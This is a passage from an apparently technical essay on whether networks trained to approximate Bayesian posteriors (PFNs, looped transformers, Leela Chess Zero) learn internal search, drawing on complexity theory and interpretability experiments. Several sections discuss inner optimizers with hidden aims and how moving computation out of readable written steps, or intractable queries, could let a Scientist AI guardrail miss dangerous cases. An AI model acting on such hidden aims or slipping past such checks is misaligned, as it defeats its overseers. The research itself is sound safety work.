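The last row has a much faster solution than scoring every rule. A random sample of 100 observations is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries, so a computer can run elimination on one sample after another and test each resulting rule on the rest of the data. This search takes roughly 10¹¹ operations, or a few minutes on an ordinary computer. With 1,000 switches, however, an error-free sample would turn up less than once in 10⁴⁵ tries. Better methods exist, but no known method is efficient. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that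 no efficient method recovers a randomly chosen rule with a constant probability of success once there are enough switches. Unlike the results about alarms, this assumption concerns typical cases. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) extends the difficulty to prediction by building noisy parity into sequences that follow a simple logistic rule. Anyone who could efficiently learn to predict those sequences well could also solve noisy parity efficiently.

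The versions with and without noise have the same hypotheses, so we can't conclude from the size of a hypothesis space alone that a network needs to search. Ortega and colleagues' position fits the noise-free version, where a direct rule replaces comparing 10³⁰ candidates.

A posterior query can also be too hard for search to help. With 1,000 switches and noise, a network that scored a million rules would cover about one in 10²⁹⁵ of the possible rules. The scores wouldn't guide it toward the right rule, because a rule with one wrong switch matches only about half the observations, the same as a rule with fifty wrong. No known method is practical at this size, so the network can do little better than answer 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 0.693, compared with an ideal of 0.325. Training can't reward a search that never reduces this loss.

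Search helps between these extremes. If only three of the 100 switches are connected, the network has 161,700 rules to compare, and a very wide layer might score them all in parallel. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that brute force on k connected switches out of n takes about nᵏ steps, and that no known method makes the exponent grow more slowly than k. With ten connected switches, there would be 1.7 × 10¹³ rules. Hubinger and colleagues' argument is strongest for problems like the three-switch one, which have no known shortcut but few enough candidates to check.

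### What fits in a fixed number of layers

Even the noise-free version takes many sequential steps, because elimination removes one switch per round and each round uses the previous round's result. If a round takes two layers, 20 switches need 40 layers and 100 switches need 200. Parallel methods that use fewer rounds still need more as the problem grows, but the number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the problem's size.

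Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with logic circuits. The class AC⁰ contains the functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. TC⁰ also allows gates that test whether at least a set number of their inputs are active. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that fixed-depth transformers with room for filler symbols compute exactly the functions in AC⁰ if their numerical precision stays constant, and exactly those in TC⁰ if it grows with the input. Neither the type of attention nor the width changes this, provided that the network can tell its input positions apart.

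TC⁰ circuits can determine whether a long row of bits contains an odd number of ones by counting them, which AC⁰ circuits can't do. A fixed-depth transformer with growing precision can therefore apply a given parity rule. Inferring the rule from observations requires solving linear equations. No fixed-depth transformer can do that at every input size if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

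Repeating layers lifts this limit. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys networks that apply the same block of layers several times. One construction determines whether a route connects two towns on a map. The first pass records which towns have a direct road between them. Each loop then marks a pair as connected if both can already reach some third town, which doubles the length of route covered. Ten loops are enough for 1,000 towns, but the construction also needs a billion filler positions as workspace. The network never picks out or ranks a route, even though the task sounds like a search.

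A language model that writes out its reasoning can extend its computation further by feeding each result into the next forward pass, for thousands of passes. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) explains that filler symbols add width and loops add depth, while written reasoning, under standard conjectures, adds more power than either but takes longer to generate. However, Le and colleagues describe a looped network that reproduces the result of m written steps in m hidden loops, given m extra positions and a wider internal state.

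These theorems describe how requirements grow with problem size. They don't determine whether 50 layers are enough for 20 switches, because for any given size, some fixed network will work. Loops and written steps only let the network run for longer, which doesn't make large noisy parity practical.

AI systems proved some long-standing conjectures in complexity theory in autumn 2026, so the assumptions here need dates. Le and colleagues, who last searched the literature on 12 October 2026, still treat TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as a conjecture. The papers that assume noisy parity is hard appeared in August 2026 or earlier. Proofs of these assumptions would strengthen the argument. An efficient method for noisy parity would remove that example, and a proof that TC⁰ = NC¹ would remove this reason to think fixed depth is a limit.

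### The amortization gap

Well before researchers trained PFNs, they noticed that answering in one pass can make approximations less accurate. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) defines the amortization gap as the difference between the best available approximation for a particular case and the one a shared network produces. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) traces the concept to work by Cremer and colleagues in 2018 and separates two sources of error. The family of distributions may be too simple to contain the posterior, or the network may pick the wrong member of the family.

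Early remedies added steps for each case. In iterative amortized inference, a network makes an initial estimate and then improves it with learned updates. Semi-amortized methods refine the network's estimate with ordinary gradient descent. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to datasets too large for one pass. Its networks read the data in small batches and, after each batch, revise model parameters, a summary of the dataset or the prediction itself. All of these methods refine one estimate and don't need to compare separate explanations.

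A better summary of the data can sometimes narrow the gap between a network's approximation and the exact posterior, without extra computation for each case. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* studies networks that summarize a dataset by averaging features of its points. If the network also averages products of those features, it gets a sufficient statistic for the spread of the posterior, and the gap shrinks much faster as data accumulate. At the measured rates, going from 10 points to 100 cuts the gap about 6-fold with the simple average and about 56-fold with the products.

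### What extra steps buy

Le and colleagues report the accuracy of Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, when the same trained model is run for different numbers of loops. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of everyday scenes, accuracy was 58.5% with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. In a separate speed test, going from 16 to 32 loops nearly halved the number of words the model could generate per second. Most HellaSwag queries seem to need a limited amount of extra computation.

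Comparisons of separately trained models give more mixed results. In one experiment that Le and colleagues discuss, a network that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for a network with 24 different layers and the same training data. But it predicted ordinary text worse, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. This is an extra log loss of about 0.065 nats per token, so training on log loss alone would favour the 24 different layers. This fits the earlier point that average loss may give little reward for skill on hard queries. The advantage in mathematics was also inconsistent. Networks that repeated 8, 6 or 4 layers to make 24 scored 0.9 points lower, 0.5 higher and 4.5 lower, respectively, than the network with 24 different layers.

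Inference networks also benefit from extra steps at run time. *ELPAC* (2026) estimates each patient's disease subtype and stage, then refines both with 1 to 50 gradient steps on that patient's data. Stage estimates improved at every number of steps, while subtype estimates stayed stable. There are few enough subtypes for the method to list them all. In *PriorGuide* (2025), which generates posterior samples by gradually removing noise, quality generally rose with computation. The best results combined 25 to 50 denoising steps with a growing number of corrective steps.

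Some methods add a step that compares candidates. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, train one network to approximate posteriors for many different models, and find that importance sampling can improve its accuracy. It draws candidates from the network's approximation and reweights them by prior times likelihood. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) refines an answer with an MCMC routine that proposes parameters, simulates data from them and favours proposals whose data resemble the real observation. Both searches run in ordinary code and use a score that engineers can read.

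These results support the claim that computation fitted to each case improves accuracy. They don't show that the improvement requires search inside the network, since much of it came from refining one estimate or from sampling outside the network.

### Hidden steps and written steps

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a device for computational efficiency, not an independent source of truth. It can propose both statements and how they depend on one another, as a chain or a branching graph. In the noise-free lamp example, this could make up for limited depth. The Explainer could write out the elimination as a series of statements such as "switches 1 and 3 are both connected or both unconnected". Each follows from two earlier ones, so the Predictor could check it in one shallow pass. With 20 switches, this would take about 190 statements. With noise, each new statement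 would be less certain than the ones it came from, so the Explainer would have to repeat the elimination on many samples, which becomes impractical as the number of switches grows.

Transformers can also write out a search. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies trees in which a few hidden end points carry rewards. At each step the model chooses a branch point to visit, and the environment returns its branches and a noisy estimate of its value. The paper proves that a transformer of constant depth can reproduce several standard search strategies exactly, because the text so far records everything the search has found. Small transformers learned to approximate these strategies from examples. An existing language model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as random choice until the researchers trained it on search records.

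*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn such a search without examples, from a reward given only when it reaches the goal. One attention head learns to track the branches already tried, and another learns to detect dead ends and turn back. After training on trees one and two levels deep, the transformer succeeds on deeper ones. The Predictor's training doesn't reward reaching a goal, so the proof doesn't show that training on log loss would produce the same search.

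Hidden loops can be faster than written steps, but they leave no readable record. In one comparison that Le and colleagues report, a coding model that refined hidden states before answering took 11.5 seconds, while one trained to write out its reasoning took 15.2. The first model used more memory, though, and the quality of the answers may have differed. Developers may therefore have a practical reason to move computation from the Explainer's statements into the layers. Doing so would weaken Bengio and colleagues' argument that an inner optimizer working through the Explainer would have to reveal its aims or contradict itself.

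Some queries will be too hard for both kinds of step. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy guarantees hold only as data and computation grow, and that being unable to compute the posterior does not in itself reward steering the world. This seems right about goals, but the guardrail still has a problem. If the predictor answered 0.5 to an intractable question about harm, the system would at least withhold its output. But suppose a hazard is present in one case in a thousand, and the evidence identifies those cases only through a rule as hard to compute as noisy parity. A well-calibrated predictor with limited computation would answer 0.001 every time, even when the exact posterior is close to 1. The guardrail would then let the dangerous cases through, even with no optimizer or dishonesty involved.

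### Telling a limit of depth from a limit of training

If a 12-layer network answers 0.5 to noise-free queries whose exact answer is 0 or 1, it may have too few layers, or training may have failed to find weights that work. Hülskamp and colleagues divide a PFN's error into three parts. Approximation error remains even with the best possible weights, estimation error comes from training on a limited number of datasets, and optimization error arises when gradient descent doesn't reach the best weights for the data it has. They could check that estimation error shrinks as expected, but could not separate the other two on realistic problems, where neither the exact posterior nor the best weights are known.

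The lamp removes part of this difficulty because its exact posterior is easy to compute. An experiment could train networks on 5, 10, 15 and 20 switches while varying the number of loops and the length of training separately. If depth is the limit, accuracy should collapse beyond a certain number of switches, and adding loops should raise that number while longer training should not. To test whether training is the limit, researchers could keep the 12 layers and either train the network on the intermediate equations as well or start it from hand-built weights. If either network succeeded, 12 layers must have been enough. Failure of both would be less conclusive, because a better training method might still exist.

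Le and colleagues describe a case in which training was clearly part of what limited a model's performance. Two versions of a language model each had four loops and the same maximum answer length. The version that received a reward signal only through its last loop solved 71.6% of a set of mathematics problems, while the version that received it through all its loops solved 86.0%. Le and colleagues also recommend varying the number of loops independently of the workspace, since many theoretical constructions increase both.

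A network might also compute the right answer and then fail to output it. Kuo and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, measure how often at least one number of loops gives the correct answer. A low rate suggests that the network lacks the computation, while a high rate suggests that it stops at the wrong time. This measure can mislead on yes-or-no questions, because eight random guesses include the right answer 99.6% of the time. For the lamp, it would be better to measure how far each loop's probability is from the exact posterior.

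If depth were the limit, a single pass could not carry out a long search on those queries, and the extra computation would have to happen in loops or written steps. Designers could then largely decide how visible that computation was. If training were the limit, better training might still produce either a direct method or a search in the existing layers, and accuracy alone would not be enough to tell which. Comparing two versions of the lamp might help distinguish them. Elimination needs more depth as the number of switches grows, whereas scoring every rule in parallel needs more width as the number of candidate rules grows. If accuracy on the noisy three-switch version rose mainly with width, and the width required kept pace with the number of candidates, that would be some evidence for the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues expect.

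## What networks trained to predict like a Bayesian compute inside

Researchers have started to examine the internal states of trained predictors to find out which kind of method each one has learned. Most of this work uses small networks and problems with a known exact posterior. That makes the results easy to check but limits what researchers can learn from them about search.

### Early comparisons with ideal predictors

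In the first systematic comparison, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), DeepMind researchers trained small recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks, such as guessing the next roll of a loaded die, and four gambling tasks, in which the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and all 14 tasks have a known ideal strategy. The trained networks' behaviour matched these strategies almost exactly, and networks that started from different random weights converged on the same behaviour.

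The researchers compared the trained network's internal workings with the ideal predictor's, using a test from computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if every state of B corresponds to a state of A, and corresponding states always give the same output for the same input. The researchers fitted one separate network to translate the ideal predictor's state (for a coin, its counts) into the trained network's state, and another to translate back. The translated states led to nearly the right outputs in both directions.

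In a control test, the ideal states often translated into the states of an untrained network about as well as into those of a trained one. The researchers suspected that a recurrent network with random weights keeps traces of its inputs, from which a translator can recover the counts. Finding information inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. Later studies test this by changing the internal state and measuring how the prediction changes.

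### Eliminating possibilities layer by layer

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for a step-by-step mechanism in small transformers. Their first task uses codes that pair each of 20 inputs with a different output. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible codes, and every training sequence uses a new one, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing them. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for another input. After 17 pairs, three outputs are left, and the exact posterior predictive gives each a probability of 1/3.

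The second task is a hidden Markov model. A system moves at random among five hidden states, and each state produces one of five visible symbols according to its own probabilities. Every sequence describes a new system and then lists the symbols it produced. The exact method, called the forward algorithm, keeps one probability for each hidden state and updates all five after each symbol.

Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the gap, in bits, between the network's uncertainty and the exact uncertainty. Complete uncertainty among five options is 2.32 bits. A six-layer transformer had an average error of 0.003 bits on the codes, and a nine-layer transformer had an error of 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov model. Two different distributions can have the same uncertainty, so the researchers also compared the full distributions, which agreed closely. A plain feed-forward network of the same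 size had errors of 1.85 bits on the codes and 0.41 bits on the hidden Markov model.

The smallest of these numbers depends on how the researchers set up the training. In a separate comparison of architectures, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov model, about 650 times as large. In the same comparison, an LSTM (the type of recurrent network used in the 2020 experiments) matched the transformer on the codes but did no better than the feed-forward network on the hidden Markov model. The early experiments may therefore have succeeded partly because their tasks were simple.

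Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages of computation in a transformer. In the first layer, attention (the operation that moves information between positions) sets up a separate direction for each possible input. In the middle layers, attention narrows to the options that still fit the evidence. The last layers keep the attention pattern the same and adjust how precisely the network represents its remaining uncertainty.

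To test this account, the researchers disabled parts of the network. Removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold. They also switched off individual attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel. On the codes, one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other, while many later heads were partly redundant. This supports the claim that later steps rely on a structure built in the first layer. Removing layers gives weaker evidence for distinct stages, because it also gives later layers inputs they never received in training.

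The evidence that the first layer's directions are unusually separate is weaker still. Their average overlap was 0.052, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, and the paper compares this with 0.082 for random vectors. But the standard formula for random directions in 192 dimensions gives about 0.058, so the trained directions may be barely more separate than random ones.

Another test ran on sequences longer than the 20-step ones in training. The researchers also trained a variant with no attention in its top two layers. The table gives the errors in bits.

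| Network | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |

The full transformer's error rose smoothly, with no jump at step 20, so it had not just memorized a 20-step calculation. But its error at 50 steps was nearly 400 times its error at 20, so it had not learned an exact copy of the forward algorithm either. The variant was almost as good in absolute terms at 20 steps but useless at 50. Both networks predicted well in training, but the procedures they learned behaved very differently outside it.

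### Whether elimination is a form of search

The network can solve the first task without representing any of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes. After 15 pairs, 120 codes are still possible, and under them the next input is equally likely to map to any of the five unused outputs. The network can therefore get the exact answer by marking the used outputs and spreading the probability evenly over the rest. Similarly, a hidden Markov model with five states has about 9.5 × 10¹³ possible paths over twenty steps, but the forward algorithm tracks only five probabilities.

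Under the definitions used so far, both tasks require only trivial internal search, like the table of three pump faults. The network may hold a few candidates separately and weight them, but it can list them all. "Filtering" is a more accurate name, because the network updates the weights on a short, fixed list of candidates as evidence arrives, and never has to propose new ones or choose which to consider. The gradual sharpening across layers also resembles iterative refinement, since each layer improves the same set of weights.

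These networks therefore don't support the prediction that large hypothesis spaces reward learned search, but they don't refute it either, because both tasks reduce to short lists.

### A belief about a hidden cause

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studies transformers with 4,051 parameters, small enough to trace most of the calculation. In the task, a cause is either positive or negative, and each of its two effects matches it with probability p. The network reads the cause and the effects as three symbols in random order and predicts each symbol from those before it. The task has three versions, called contexts, each with its own symbols and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

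The researchers trained each network to predict the cause after seeing both effects in two contexts but not in the third, so it could succeed in the third only by applying the method it had learned in the other two. They trained 45 networks, 15 for each choice of the third context.

With p = 0.8, one positive effect makes the odds of a positive cause 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. Two positive effects make the odds 16 to 1, or about 0.94, and one positive and one negative effect cancel out. An exact predictor therefore has to use both the direction and the amount of the evidence.

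The networks handle the direction and amount of evidence separately. Their attention roughly averages the two symbols, and the average of two positives is the same as one positive, so the internal state then shows only whether the evidence is positive, negative or balanced. The amount of evidence enters at the final normalization, which divides the state by its own size. Each symbol also carries a component identifying its variable. Averaging two symbols partly cancels these components, so the state shrinks, and dividing by a smaller number makes the signal about the cause stronger.

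The researchers then pushed the internal state along the direction that seemed to represent the cause. If this direction works as a belief, the push should also change the prediction for the unseen second effect. When the cause is positive with probability 0.8, the second effect should be positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the cause's probability rises to 0.94, the second effect's should rise to about 0.76. Over a range of pushes, the two predictions moved together much as Bayes' rule requires.

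In the context with the missing training, the networks identified the right variable and shifted their predictions in the right direction, but were not confident enough. The state shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so the second piece of evidence had too little effect. The networks could still handle an unfamiliar combination without comparing candidates, because symbols with the same role had similar internal representations. A direct method can therefore partly adapt to cases that training never covered, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as an advantage of search. However, the networks' low confidence shows that such a method can be inaccurate where training never corrected it.

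### What prior-data fitted networks keep from a dataset

Sharma and colleagues studied seven PFNs, including four publicly released models for tabular data. They asked whether the networks represent how quickly the underlying curve varies. A predictor needs this quantity because each reading helps predict more distant points when the curve varies slowly.

The researchers fed the seven networks sine waves of different frequencies and tried to read each frequency from a weighted sum of the activations. The weighted sum explained at least 95% of the variation in frequency in every network. One network had trained only on step-shaped functions produced by decision trees, which contain no waves. In trained versions of this network, the method explained 95% of the variation, compared with 9% in versions with random weights.

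The researchers tested whether the networks use this information by running a network once on each of two waves and copying internal states from the second run into the first. A score of 1 means the prediction switches completely to the second wave. In one PFN, copying the state after the first block of layers scored 0.999, while copying it before that block had no effect, so a single round of attention was enough to collect the frequency.

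In the network trained on decision trees, copying only the 16 of 192 directions most closely related to frequency scored 0.68 on average, while copying 16 random directions scored 0.06. The researchers repeated the experiment with eight pairs of real datasets, choosing directions by how much the activations varied along them. At the middle layer, copying the top 64 directions produced 85% to 95% of the achievable effect in seven pairs and 59% in the eighth.

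These results fit the position of Ortega and colleagues, in which a network compresses a dataset into a small summary and predicts from it. However, a network that compared many frequencies and kept the best one would also store that frequency. Because the frequency appears after one block, a long chain of trial and error is unlikely, but one wide layer could still compare several frequencies at once. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they found where the information is stored and that the network uses it, but not how attention constructs it. The summary is also harder to read for more complex signals. For mixtures of two waves, a weighted sum explained only half the variation in the two frequencies and their strengths.

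### Layers as steps of refinement

*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows theoretically how to set a transformer's weights so that each layer performs one step of a standard method for solving linear equations. After enough layers, the network has computed the mean and variance of a Gaussian process prediction, and a small final network converts these into probabilities.

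A single reading is enough to show the idea. Suppose the quantity of interest has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument with noise variance 0.25 gives a reading of 1. The exact posterior mean is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Start with an estimate u = 0 and let each layer apply

u ← u + 0.5(1 − 1.25u)

The estimate moves through 0.5, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.78, and each layer cuts the remaining error to 37.5% of what it was.

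The same step size fails on larger datasets. With ten identical readings, the update becomes u ← u + 0.5(10 − 10.25u), and the estimate jumps to 5 and then to about −15.6. Normalized attention, which divides by the total attention weight, changes the update to u ← u + 0.5(1 − 1.025u), which settles at the correct value of about 0.976. The researchers saw the same pattern in trained networks. Those without normalization failed outside the training range of 64 to 128 data points, while normalized ones remained stable.

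Error also fell steadily as the number of layers rose from 2 to 32, and for a given depth, error grew with the size of the dataset. In the theory, a depth roughly proportional to the number of data points is enough for one common type of curve.

This is a simple case of iterative refinement, and it fits the broader view that transformers perform gradient descent in context. The steps reduce the sum of a squared error and a penalty, but the layers compute only corrections to the estimate, not the sum itself. It is therefore doubtful that the network counts as an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

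Kang and colleagues say their construction does not show that ordinary training finds this method. The networks they trained also kept much of the construction's structure, which made refinement easier to learn than it would be in a standard transformer.

### Where the approximation fails

Practical PFNs are trained on priors with no exact formula. The priors used for current table models generate data from random causal graphs with hidden variables, sudden jumps and up to 32 nodes, and even MCMC can't provide a reliable reference for them. In October 2026, Hülskamp and colleagues therefore tested a compromise that kept realistic inputs from such a prior but generated the labels with a random neural network of up to 369 weights. They ran 24 long MCMC chains for each test task as a reference.

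The PFNs came close to the reference with both realistic and simple Gaussian inputs, for datasets of 4 to 4,096 points. Regression tasks gave similar results, except that the PFN was too uncertain at intermediate dataset sizes when the data contained little noise. In those tasks, the posterior narrows quickly as data arrive, and the network's predictions narrowed more slowly.

On the classification tasks with Gaussian inputs, the worst tenth of inputs accounted for over 80% of the remaining error with 1,024 points or more. These inputs lay near the boundary between the two labels. The PFN's distance from the pooled reference was 1.7 times that of a single chain at 64 points and 5.5 times at 4,096 points. At the larger size, its prediction fell outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs. Stretching the inputs beyond their usual range widened the gap further.

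Despite these errors, the PFN's probabilities were well calibrated on average. Events it gave a 70% probability would happen about 70% of the time, even though the exact posterior for a particular input might be quite different. A guardrail that acts on individual answers, like the one in Scientist AI, needs probabilities that are close to the exact posterior for each input.

Training on more tasks and using larger networks each reduced disagreement between PFNs, but neither eliminated it. When Hülskamp and colleagues trained several PFNs independently and ran them on real datasets, pairs of networks disagreed about the most likely label in 9.1% of cases. A much larger set of training tasks reduced this only to 7.6%. In a separate comparison, increasing the networks from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters lowered disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%.

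The errors in this study grew with the amount of data and the strangeness of the inputs, which are different from the number of hypotheses. *SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) bears more directly on the number of hypotheses. Its network estimates which of up to 500 variables influence an outcome. There are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible subsets of 500 variables, but the network avoids listing them by giving each variable its own probability. On tasks small enough for an exact calculation, a longer-trained version's decisions to include or exclude variables had an expected penalty only 0.015 per variable above the minimum, on a scale where a decision certain to be wrong counts as 1.

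SelectPFN struggled to detect variables that matter only in combination, like the two valves whose positions are useful only together. Neither variable in such a pair appears important on its own, and 500 variables form 124,750 possible pairs. In one test with 800 observations, the network detected these variables 6% of the time when its training prior did not specifically include pure interactions. Adding tasks with such interactions raised the rate to 36%, and a larger network reached 52%.

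Part of this failure would affect an exact Bayesian too. Luo proves that when the prior gives little weight to the right kind of structure, the exact posterior also needs more data to detect the variable. A larger network did better, which suggests that approximation error caused some of the remaining misses. One would expect a network without search to do worse on pure interactions, but these figures don't show whether the errors come from the number of candidates or the difficulty of the signal. It is still unknown whether errors grow with the hypothesis space itself.

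Luo also proves that a low average training loss does not guarantee accurate selection for a particular true model, which is a version of the earlier point about rare queries.

### A task that could reveal search

The studies that trace a network's computation most closely use problems that can be solved exactly in a few steps. Studies of harder priors measure accuracy or locate information inside the network, but they don't trace how the network derives that information. Neither kind of study shows what a network does when direct computation fails.

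The noisy lamp with three connected switches out of 100 would be a better test, because an ordinary program can compute its exact posterior even though no shortcut is known. If a network learned to predict the lamp well, researchers could look inside it for each rule's score and then change those scores.

The lamp shows the wrong state one time in ten, so by Bayes' rule each extra observation that a rule matches multiplies its odds by nine. Suppose rule A matches two more observations than rule B, no other rule comes close, and the two disagree about a new setting. Rule A is then 81 times as probable as B, and the network should give the state A predicts a probability of 0.89. If researchers raised the network's internal score for B by two matches, that probability should fall to 0.5.

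A network that used a direct rule would have no separate score for B to change. Failing to find such a score would be weaker evidence than finding one, since the network might store its scores in a form that researchers don't recognize. The noise-free lamp, which can be solved by elimination, would be a useful control.

Connecting more switches would make the test harder. Four connected switches allow 3.9 million rules, and ten allow far too many for a network to list. Researchers wouldn't need to score every rule, which they couldn't do either, because the program that generates the data records the true wiring. With 300 observations, the exact posterior would almost certainly concentrate on the true rule. A network that still predicted well would have to use either a guided search or a shortcut that nobody has found.

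## Whether networks trained on the answers of a search learn to search

The lamp experiment is only a proposal, but researchers have studied a similar case in chess. A chess engine may examine thousands of continuations before it chooses a move. A network trained on the engine's choices has to reproduce them in one forward pass, mostly for positions that were not in its training data. Training such a network closely resembles amortized inference.

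The labels in PFN training, though, are random draws from a simulator, so nobody has to calculate a posterior, while the labels in chess training are the results of a compute-intensive search. In both cases the network receives only questions and answers, without the steps in between.

### How Leela learns from tree search

Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine similar to AlphaZero. Its network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. Hand-written code then uses both outputs to guide a tree search and plays the move that the search visited most.

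In training, the policy has to predict how a search divided its visits. If a search makes 300 visits to one move and 100 to another, the targets are 0.75 and 0.25. The loss is lowest when the policy outputs those numbers, for the same reason that a PFN's loss is lowest at the posterior predictive. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, which had learned from searches run by an earlier model. They removed the tree search and examined the policy alone.

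### A move two turns ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. These studies count each side's moves separately, so the third move is the player's second. The researchers discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those, and every puzzle that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

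The network keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers slightly altered the board, choosing changes that affected Leela's output much more than the weaker network's. They ran the network on both boards and copied the state of one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original. At layer 10, copying the state of the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

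One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing the single attention weight that links these squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing all the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer lines. These heads seem to help work out what the piece could do after it arrives.

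A simple classifier predicted the third move from the network's internal states with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights. The interventions show that the network also uses this information.

These results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, because the researchers chose puzzles that seemed to require it. Their filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, up from 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the other 17%. The researchers also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares candidate moves.

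### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. The further ahead a move was, the less accurately a classifier could read it. For the seventh move, accuracy was low but better than for a random network. The layer-12 head also appeared to carry information back from the fifth move's square. Its behaviour depended much more on the pattern of squares in a three-move sequence than on whether that sequence came early or late in the line. This suggests that the network reuses a general mechanism at different distances.

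The opponent's moves are harder to explain. In a tree search, the opponent's replies determine whether a line works. A classifier could partly recover these moves, but copying the states of their squares had little direct effect on the output. Jenner and colleagues had found the same and suggested that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious.

Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This would be expected if the network judges each move by what follows it, but Cruz could not establish whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

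In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of a newer Leela network into features, units that each respond to a pattern such as an enemy knight or a square that a rook defends. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they listed the 100 features that influenced it most. The average overlap between the lists corresponds to about 13 shared features, or about three when the network clearly favoured one move. Removing a feature also affected other features on the same list far more than those on the other list. The network therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel and largely separately.

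Separate candidates with separate scores meet part of the definition of internal search. But the network's design guarantees some of this, because its output layer scores every move by the piece's starting and landing squares. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so comparing them is another case of choosing from a short, fixed list. Only the experiment with two lines suggests that the network compares longer sequences. A tree search also expands one continuation after another and uses what it has found to decide where to look next, and none of these studies found that process inside the network.

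### A correct move that the last layer overrides

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They read a policy from each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In 8,648 puzzles, at least one intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. These "forgotten" puzzles are not rare, since the network solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the correct line involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

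The look-ahead tests gave similar results on forgotten puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large influence, and a classifier could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Once the first correct move had been played, the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. In 97% of cases, its value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose.

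The researchers suspected that late layers bias the network toward safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations after layer 13 in a direction that gives less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network then solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The shift also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random shifts had much less effect.

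When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training loss would have pushed the network towards the solution if these positions had appeared in training. The last layer still makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for the policy one layer earlier. Training on average loss can favour a layer that helps in most positions even if it does harm in a few rare ones.

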